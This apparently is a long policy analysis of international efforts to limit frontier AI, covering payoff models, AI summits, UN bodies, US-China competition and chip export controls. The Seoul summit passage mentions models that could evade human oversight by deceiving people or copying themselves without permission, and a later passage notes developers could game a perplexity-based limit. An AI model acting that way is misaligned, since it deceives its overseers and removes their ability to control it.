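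Public opinion in the United States matters more than opinion elsewhere because an agreement on frontier models needs American consent. Americans are divided by party, with 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thinking it is important for the country to lead in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). A president who signed an agreement to limit these models could therefore face more opposition from one party than the other, and a successor could withdraw.

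Dependence on foreign suppliers may influence governments more than public opinion does. Countries such as the Emirates and Singapore use AI heavily but have no leading models of their own, so they rely on models from abroad. Chatham House describes developing countries as dependent on technology from the United States or China.

To add this dependence to the payoff model, suppose that losing all access to foreign AI would cost a country 20% of a year's income at full use. The country at 70% use would lose 14% if its supplier cut it off but only 2% under the agreement, so it would sign if the supplier insisted. The country at 27% would gain 2.3% from the agreement but lose 5.4% if cut off, so it would refuse to sign if its supplier told it to. Uneven use then affects how much each country stands to gain or lose, but the suppliers largely decide whether it signs. Suppliers would rarely have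 to make such a threat openly, and it would be less effective against a country that could switch between American and Chinese models.

### Why a major power might refuse to sign

Many sceptics think the suppliers themselves will never sign. Chatham House makes a short version of this case when it notes that the United States can regulate its companies at home. Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer's *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) makes a fuller one, arguing that American leadership in AI is a pillar of national security and that other countries would catch up with or overtake the United States if it accepted limits. McBride and Thierer also think illiberal states would not keep such an agreement, and that any state will cheat if its security or prosperity is at stake.

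McBride and Thierer also doubt that governments could agree on what counts as safe, or that anyone could monitor the result. Nuclear weapons can be monitored because they need rare and bulky materials, but checking AI would require access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give. They also consider fears about AI and weapons of mass destruction exaggerated. If they are right, the agreement in the payoff model lowers the chance of catastrophe by much less than half a percentage point. A reduction of a tenth of a point would bring a benefit of 1% of a year's income, and any country at more than 10% intensity would lose by signing.

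Some theorists think rivals would race however large the shared catastrophe would be, as they do in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This can happen if each side expects the other to go ahead regardless. Holding back then doesn't prevent the catastrophe, so each side considers only the advantage of being first.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that restraint can be in a state's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) or to pause. It assumes a 15% chance that an AI built in a race causes a catastrophe. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the formulas are simple enough to check.

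The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Suppose two evenly matched states are fairly certain superintelligence is possible, and the loser gets nothing. The formulas then imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But a state will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these two values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the obstacle to a pause is a lack of trust.

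If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Ding's argument supports this version because it implies that a country can come second at the frontier and still do well. A country with a moderate lead will join a mutual pause at a threshold of 0.4, while the one behind will join only at 2.8. The country behind would then be harder to persuade, although McBride and Thierer write about the one in front.

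The model leaves out the loss from delay, which matters most to heavy users. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize safely. If a state that paused gave up a tenth of the prize, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. The threshold also rises, to 2.9, if the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%. A government that accepts the formulas could still refuse to pause because it thinks the danger is small or expects large gains from using AI soon.

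*Strategic Preemption* and Roussel and colleagues differ on whether one state's restraint does any good while the other races. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state that pauses against an evenly matched racing rival still wins 18% of the time, and there is no catastrophe when it wins. That chance makes pausing worthwhile if the catastrophe would be bad enough. If the racing side always won, pausing alone would be pointless however bad the catastrophe.

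In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the rival will race anyway. They argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that winning may bring smaller benefits than advocates of racing think. If they are right about the first point, the United States could reduce Chinese effort by slowing down, which McBride and Thierer think very unlikely. There is little evidence for either view because neither country has tried slowing down.

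Chatham House's point about regulating at home is easier to answer. American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so domestic law alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than the length of the American lead. A longer delay requires China to hold back too, and the United States would have to offer something in return. The sceptics are right that a government that sees no serious danger has no reason to sign, but one that does see serious danger can't get what it wants from domestic law alone.

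Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But company leaders can't sign treaties, and critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms from new competitors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty they believe would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

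## How has the gap between countries shaped negotiations so far?

Governments have held four AI summits and one United Nations (UN) dialogue on AI since November 2023. None produced a binding limit on AI models. The early meetings concentrated on catastrophic risks, but later ones dealt mostly with access to AI and economic development.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop safety policies at home, but took on no specific duties. The declaration has little more than a sentence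 on help for developing countries. The signatories included all seven countries with a model in Microsoft's 2025 top 200, among them the United States and China, but only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

Governments came closest to discussing limits in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) gives their two examples. A model could help a terrorist group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in France. But China signed neither their statement nor the shorter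 declaration that ten national leaders and the EU had agreed the day before.

The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 brought together participants from over 100 countries to "bridge digital divides", according to the official statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories called for wider access to AI, less market concentration and a global dialogue on governance (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). They did not adopt the thresholds ministers had hoped for in Seoul. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the statement didn't deal properly with national security.

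The Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all signed the declaration. The full text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), shows how so many rivals could agree. It never uses the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Governments took note of a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others could copy, and principles for retraining workers. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

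| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Access, sustainability, market concentration |
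| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Access and development |

The signatory counts for Paris and Delhi grew after the summits ended. The Brussels Times reported 58 countries on the last day in Paris, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 two days later. For Delhi, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave an early total of 88, which included international organisations.

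The agenda changed much more than the mix of countries did, so the arrival of poorer countries with their own priorities probably doesn't fully explain the change. Low- and middle-income countries made up a little over a third of the signatories at Bletchley and a little under half in Delhi. African countries went from 3 of 28 signatories (11%) to 12 of 90 (13%). Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, signed at Bletchley and in Seoul but not in Delhi.

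The changes of host and of American government probably mattered at least as much. Hosts have a lot of influence over a summit's subject, and India had helped to organise the Paris summit before hosting its own. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under Joe Biden, then refused in Paris and signed in Delhi under Donald Trump, whose administration opposed new international rules. A declaration about access that imposed no duties suited both a government that wanted more AI and one that wanted no regulation. Barrett warned that environmental treaties can attract nearly every country by asking for very little, and the same applies here.

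### Who takes part

The World Bank used UN data from 2024 to examine which countries had joined seven AI governance agreements and initiatives outside the UN. These include the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies. The seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all seven. Another 68 countries had joined at least one, and 118 had joined none.

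Nearly all of the 118 countries are in three regions. Every country in the UN's Western group had joined something, as had all but one of the 23 in its Eastern European group. But 25 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries had joined nothing, along with 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 48 of the 54 in Africa.

These data predate the Paris and Delhi summits. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, and 90 signed in Delhi, so at least 15 of the Delhi signatories were newcomers. Counting Delhi would cut the number of countries that had joined none from 118 to 103 or fewer. The data also leave out regional agreements. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali, about four times as many African countries as signed in Delhi. African governments are willing to discuss rules for AI, so their absence elsewhere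 probably has more to do with who organises the meetings and whom they invite than with reluctance to take part.

Signing a declaration gives a country little influence over what happens next. Technical standards may matter more because they determine what companies have to do to call a system safe or fair. Developing countries make up about a third of the members of the main international standards committee for AI, according to the World Bank, and many lack the specialists to participate actively.

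The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its signatories include European countries as well as Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Countries that join the treaty promise to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty doesn't limit how capable a model may be, and some campaigners consider it too vague because each government can choose whether to apply the obligations directly to private companies or take other measures instead.

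In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies meant to include everybody, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states can speak. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

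Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, alongside opportunities, divides between countries, and human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* shows that participants spent less time than the ministers in Seoul on what developers should be allowed to build, and more on whether other countries can check the AI they buy. Developing countries wanted help with testing models, setting standards for government purchases, and reporting incidents. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of capacity for oversight one of the least-discussed AI divides. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected that too many of these discussions take place in Geneva.

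### Who can judge a frontier model

The United Nations' scientific panel agreed with Aneja, finding in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, and two each from the United States and China. All members serve as individuals, and their findings don't commit any government.

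The panel didn't count the countries that lack this expertise, but its other figures make the finding plausible. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Countries can learn to test models without building them. Singapore, for example, has set up a safety institute. Even experts in capable governments depend on AI companies for test data, and mostly see only what the companies choose to share.

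A government that can't assess a model has to rely on someone else's judgement, often that of the company selling it or that company's government. This particularly affects negotiations over thresholds. The ministers in Seoul included those of Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, but a minister without technical staff can do little more than accept or reject a threshold that others have worked out.

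Countries with little AI also disagree about whether dangerous models should concern them. In his foreword to the World Development Report, Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, advised developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" about the possibility that AI could destroy the human race. He thinks they should worry more about being late to a new technology again. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. In Shanghai in July 2026, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, similarly argued that countries first have to be able to seize the opportunities and that governance should not begin with regulation (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

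The United Nations panel came to nearly the opposite conclusion about risk, judging the Global South "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand or limit the damage. The panel also found that models more readily produce unsafe answers in languages with little training text, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use. It gave the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

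The panel's claim would strengthen the case for a safety agreement in countries that use little AI. In the payoff model from the previous section, the country with 27% AI use gained 2.3% of a year's income by joining. If weak hospitals and few security experts meant that a catastrophe cost it fifteen years of income instead of ten, its gain would rise to 4.8%. But the panel didn't estimate how much greater the harm would be, and that probably depends on the kind of attack. An engineered disease would do more damage where there are few hospitals, while a cyberattack may do less where few services are online.

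Gill's advice makes sense only if developing countries can do nothing about catastrophic risk, since worrying about it would take time that officials could spend on electricity or schools. If these countries could influence an agreement, they would have reason to try, because an AI-designed disease would spread beyond rich countries. The rest of the World Bank's report is more cautious than the foreword. Its governance chapter warns of irreversible harm if governments fail to regulate AI, and urges developing countries to join the UN Dialogue and the summits.

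### What China and the United States offer

China and the United States have also made competing offers to countries that depend on foreign AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the 2026 conference, Chen reported, Beijing was courting the Global South with training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global governance. These efforts build on the Digital Silk Road, a programme China began in 2015 to build mobile networks, undersea cables, data centres and AI laboratories in developing countries.

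In return, China mainly wants political support. Governments that join a Chinese-led organisation make it more likely that China will shape the rules. China also gains customers, and governments that install its equipment will find it expensive to switch later. Many countries may still think this a fair exchange for a data centre they couldn't otherwise afford.

Through the American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025, the United States promotes the export of "full-stack" commercial packages of hardware, software and services to its allies. Buyers get some of the best technology available, but take most of it from one country. According to the World Bank, both powers want such customers because each additional country spreads the cost of development over more users and helps the supplier's rules become the global standard.

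The Pax Silica Declaration, which the United States launched in 2025, covers the AI supply chain from raw materials to finished systems. Its signatories aim to secure supplies, explore joint investments, protect sensitive technologies and reduce their exposure to coercion. When the World Bank wrote its report, 14 countries besides the United States had signed, of which only India and the Philippines were developing countries. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which have the world's highest shares of people using AI, had also signed. Protecting sensitive technologies probably means helping to keep them from China, so signatories may find it harder to accept China's offer as well.

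Most Pax Silica signatories rely on the United States for defence and trade much more than it relies on them. The World Bank takes this as a sign that dependence influences which technology a country chooses. The evidence is only suggestive, because old allies would probably have cooperated on chips anyway. The World Bank also cites the earlier dispute over genetically modified crops, in which countries with closer ties to the EU tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety early, while those closer to the United States were slower or never supported it. Powerful countries may be able to influence others in this way without threatening them.

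Companies can put pressure on governments too. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for breaking consumer and privacy laws. Meta then said it might withdraw from the country. A smaller country would find it hard to enforce a safety rule on a supplier that runs its hospitals' software if the supplier could respond in the same way.

The United States has signed up mostly countries with money, chips or heavy AI use, while China has concentrated on countries that still lack the basics. A large country can deal with both, as India has by signing Pax Silica and working with China on the summits. Neither Chen nor the World Bank describes an offer that requires a country to accept limits on dangerous models. China and the United States are therefore using their influence to win customers and supporters rather than to improve safety.

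### Limits that companies might agree

The American and Chinese governments have sometimes dealt with AI risks directly. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By 2026 distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, had become a source of conflict. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. This dispute makes cooperation on safety harder, because a country that lets foreign experts test its models also gives them a chance to collect outputs for distillation.

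With governments making little progress, American companies have started to discuss limits themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

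OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that no developer could go below without showing its safeguards. Such a limit is attractive because developers could compare very different models with a single number.

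Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly without making it worse at programming. Kaplan also expected a limit based on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. His objection fits the finding by Bengio and colleagues that capability gains increasingly come after the initial training.

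A deal between American companies would exclude Chinese developers unless the American companies invited them and both governments allowed it. According to the UN panel, the United States produced 55% of the notable models of 2025, and the United States and China together produced 88%. Not all notable models are frontier models, but an agreement without China would clearly leave out the American companies' main competitors.

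Countries that use AI heavily but don't build frontier models, such as the Emirates and Singapore, would have no seat either, although they lose the most from a delay in the payoff model. Countries that use little AI would be safer if the limits worked, but they would have no say in which safeguards count as adequate. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English might comply with the limit with a model that is easy to misuse in Swahili.

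A deal among a few countries is much easier to reach and, according to Barrett's theory, easier to keep. But most governments would have no stake in it. A government that had no part in setting the limit would have less reason to turn away a developer who wanted to evade it by renting data centres there.

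## Can control of AI chips work when demand for them is spreading?

A government that wants to limit frontier AI can control chips more easily than models, because anybody can copy a model file, but a company has to make a chip, ship it and install it in a data centre. At several steps of production, a single supplier has 80% or more of the market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of those that run AI.

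Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. The United Nations panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15% is in China, and 10% is elsewhere. These estimates cover only machines that researchers know about. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them, so China's true share may be somewhat higher.

The United States controls this trade through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of its Commerce Department that licenses exports. Many chips made abroad with American technology also need a licence from the bureau, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling them to a Chinese buyer.

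The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one.

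The bureau first restricted sales to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they bought chips. Some Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls. Since then the rules have had to cover where a chip goes, who owns it and, most recently, who uses it.

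### Rationing by country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted buyers into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. China and the other embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out. Buyers everywhere else faced a cap, which rose if they or their governments accepted conditions.

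The table gives the rations for this large middle group. The last column divides each limit by the TPP of one H100.

| Who could buy | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A whole country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
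| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A company earned approval by agreeing to strict security measures, including disclosure of its ties to Chinese government or military bodies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every chip a company bought under a licence before approval counted against its host country's total, but after approval the company had its own allowance. Cloud companies from the trusted countries could get a broader approval to build data centres around the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in trusted countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

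The bureau set the company allowances to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. It wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. The rule placed no new limits on using AI over the internet, so a Brazilian firm could still have used American models as much as it liked. In effect, the rule limited the building of frontier models but not their use, which is close to what a safety agreement on training would do.

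But the rule fitted poorly with the spread of AI. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle group despite their heavy use of AI, as was Israel, which builds its own models. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the trusted list, although companies trade freely across the bloc. The basic national ration also ignored population, allowing one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 120 in Singapore, though approved companies could have brought more chips into both countries.

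The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the later rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The episode therefore shows only how governments reacted to the prospect of rationing by country, not whether rationing would have kept large clusters out of the wrong hands.

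### Sales to China and rentals abroad

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to judge some sales case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in TPP but has more and faster memory, falls within these limits, but its newer Blackwell chips don't.

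Sellers must show that the exports won't leave American customers short, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. According to the Federal Register, Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers so that nobody barred from buying the chips can use them remotely.

These conditions still allow large numbers of chips. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to sell 500,000 to China. That is ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic ration for the whole of India until the end of 2027. An Indian official comparing the two rules would struggle to see the principle behind them. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

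Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the first rule aimed specifically at this. It requires a licence for the chips rather than for the rental. Anyone who exports or resells advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts renting them out in this way.

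"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked buildings. Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban all large rentals. It exempts chips used for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can train language models, so somebody would have to check that they weren't also being used for that.

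DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. At that rate, 760 chips would take about five months. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster at one site, but the company could still repeat the main step in building a model that was good two years ago. It could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. It would struggle to spread a single training run across them, but it could easily use them to answer customers' questions.

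The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An exporter could therefore supply chips to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to supply a Malaysian company. Singapore was on the list even though it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

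The bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export system. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 2027. In the same document, the bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

### Bills before Congress

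Congress may soon make the controls harder to loosen. Faisal reports that, as of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three export bills was yet law.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use of chips in overseas data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give America's partners 150 days to match American controls, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

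Each bill addresses a different weakness in the existing controls. A ban on selling chips achieves less if companies can rent them or smugglers can move them, and buying, renting and smuggling all matter less if China can make its own. Beijing objected to the package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure a year earlier, so the agreement among leaders doesn't guarantee that the text will survive.

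Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix 2026) gives the opening exchanges. Days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that lets auditors track its chips.

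### More customers and more leaks

As AI spreads, more companies and governments want chips, which gives the countries that control the supply more bargaining power. A hospital group in Indonesia that wants 2,000 chips, for example, could agree to audits in exchange for them. The Diffusion Rule applied this idea and would have allowed companies that met its security conditions to receive several times a country's basic ration.

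So far, however, the conditions have mostly been meant to protect the chips and models from theft and resale. American rules don't require a foreign buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or report incidents. A government could add these duties to a licence, but it would be asking customers to do something its own companies might not have to do.

Wider demand also creates more opportunities for diversion. If 1% of exported chips are diverted, that is 10,000 chips when exports are a million and 50,000 when they are five million. How much this increase matters depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. The allowances in the Diffusion Rule imply that a frontier training run in 2027 would need more than 320,000 H100s or their equivalent. If frontier clusters grow as fast as exports, a smuggler who always gets 1% comes no closer to matching them. But the computing power needed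 for a given dangerous ability doesn't rise with the frontier, and it tends to fall as methods improve. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting the largest training runs than to keeping older abilities away from a determined group.

More governments also want computing power of their own. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University show in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) that this can mean several things. A government may want data centres on its territory, so that its courts and inspectors can reach them. It may want a domestic company to own them, so that a foreign parent can't switch them off. Or it may want chips from a domestic supplier, or at least a friendly one. These goals can conflict. A country that invites Amazon to build a data centre gains computing power on its territory but depends more on an American owner, and one that buys chips for a domestic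 company still depends on Nvidia.

The Oxford researchers found AI chips in the leading cloud companies' data centres in just over 30 countries. Many of these countries relied on data centres with American or Chinese owners, and almost all relied on chips designed in the United States. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), divided countries into those hosting chips suited to training, those hosting chips better suited to running finished models, and those with neither. It argued that a state with computing power on its territory is better placed to impose rules on AI.

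The spread of data centres is less worrying than the number of possible leaks suggests, because each new host country, though a place where smugglers might find a buyer, also has a government that could inspect the site and enforce a limit on training. Whether a government does this depends partly on how it got its chips. The November rule makes it easier for Malaysia to host American-owned computing power than to own any. Washington probably trusts American owners more, and can certainly punish them more easily. But under this arrangement, a government that wanted a national company to own the chips gets the least control over what happens on its own territory, and may be less willing to police it for someone else.

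### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have complained about the controls for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times in November 2026, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in how much damage Washington thinks the controls are doing. Still, they would not have rented chips abroad and smuggled others in if they had enough at home.

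The controls' results look less impressive at the frontier, where Microsoft estimated in 2025 that China was six months or less behind the United States. Computing power alone would suggest a much longer gap. The United States has five times as much computing power as China in the 500 largest machines. The Diffusion Rule's allowances for approved companies, which the bureau designed to follow the growth of the largest clusters, rise 2.7-fold between late 2025 and late 2026. At that rate, China's computing power would take about 19 months to grow fivefold (ln 5 / ln 2.7 = 1.6 years).

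Part of the difference probably comes from the figures themselves. American computing power is divided among several rival companies, and much of it serves customers, so the national total is a poor guide to the computing power behind any single training run. The UN panel's count also assigns each supercomputer to the country that owns or hosts it, so it can miss computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese developers also found ways to get more from limited computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules, which limited how quickly chips could exchange data, and its engineers wrote software that reduced the delay. Distillation and open-weight models can also make up for some of the computing power a developer lacks.

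Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Companies could also buy H800s legally until the autumn of 2023 and rent chips abroad for much longer, so the controls took effect late and unevenly. The small gap in ability in 2025 is therefore evidence about controls with large loopholes. One possible explanation for it is that chips matter less than US officials think, in which case tighter rules will also disappoint. Another is that the controls were already hindering Chinese developers and will hinder them more now that officials are closing the rental route. Moonshot's expectation supports the second explanation. A good test would be whether Chinese releases become less frequent during 2027 and whether the gap in ability grows at the same time, since a company might release fewer but better models.

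Controls can also speed up the Chinese chip development they are meant to prevent, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia turn to domestic chip makers such as Huawei. That was the commercial argument for allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. Opponents reply that China would pursue its own chips anyway, and that imported chips help its AI developers in the meantime. The MATCH Act addresses the problem more directly by targeting the foreign machines that Chinese chip makers still depend on, but it requires the Netherlands and Japan to accept American decisions about their own exports.

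### What rationing costs in goodwill

Critics of tiered access argue that it turns countries that don't build frontier models against the idea of a safety agreement. A government placed in a lower tier may suspect that a safety rule is another way to keep it there. The protests before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn support this argument, because they came from America's partners as well as from chip companies that would have lost sales. China can use such grievances when it offers countries data centres and a seat in its own AI organisation.

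The governments that protested might still have cooperated, especially if they had no other supplier. In the earlier payoff model, the country at 70% use would lose 14% of a year's income without foreign AI, so in principle it would accept conditions costing up to that amount. If Chinese suppliers could replace half of what it lost, it would accept conditions costing only up to 7%. Resentment makes a government keener to look for another supplier, but its bargaining position improves only if one exists, and no other supplier can yet provide the most advanced chips in large numbers.

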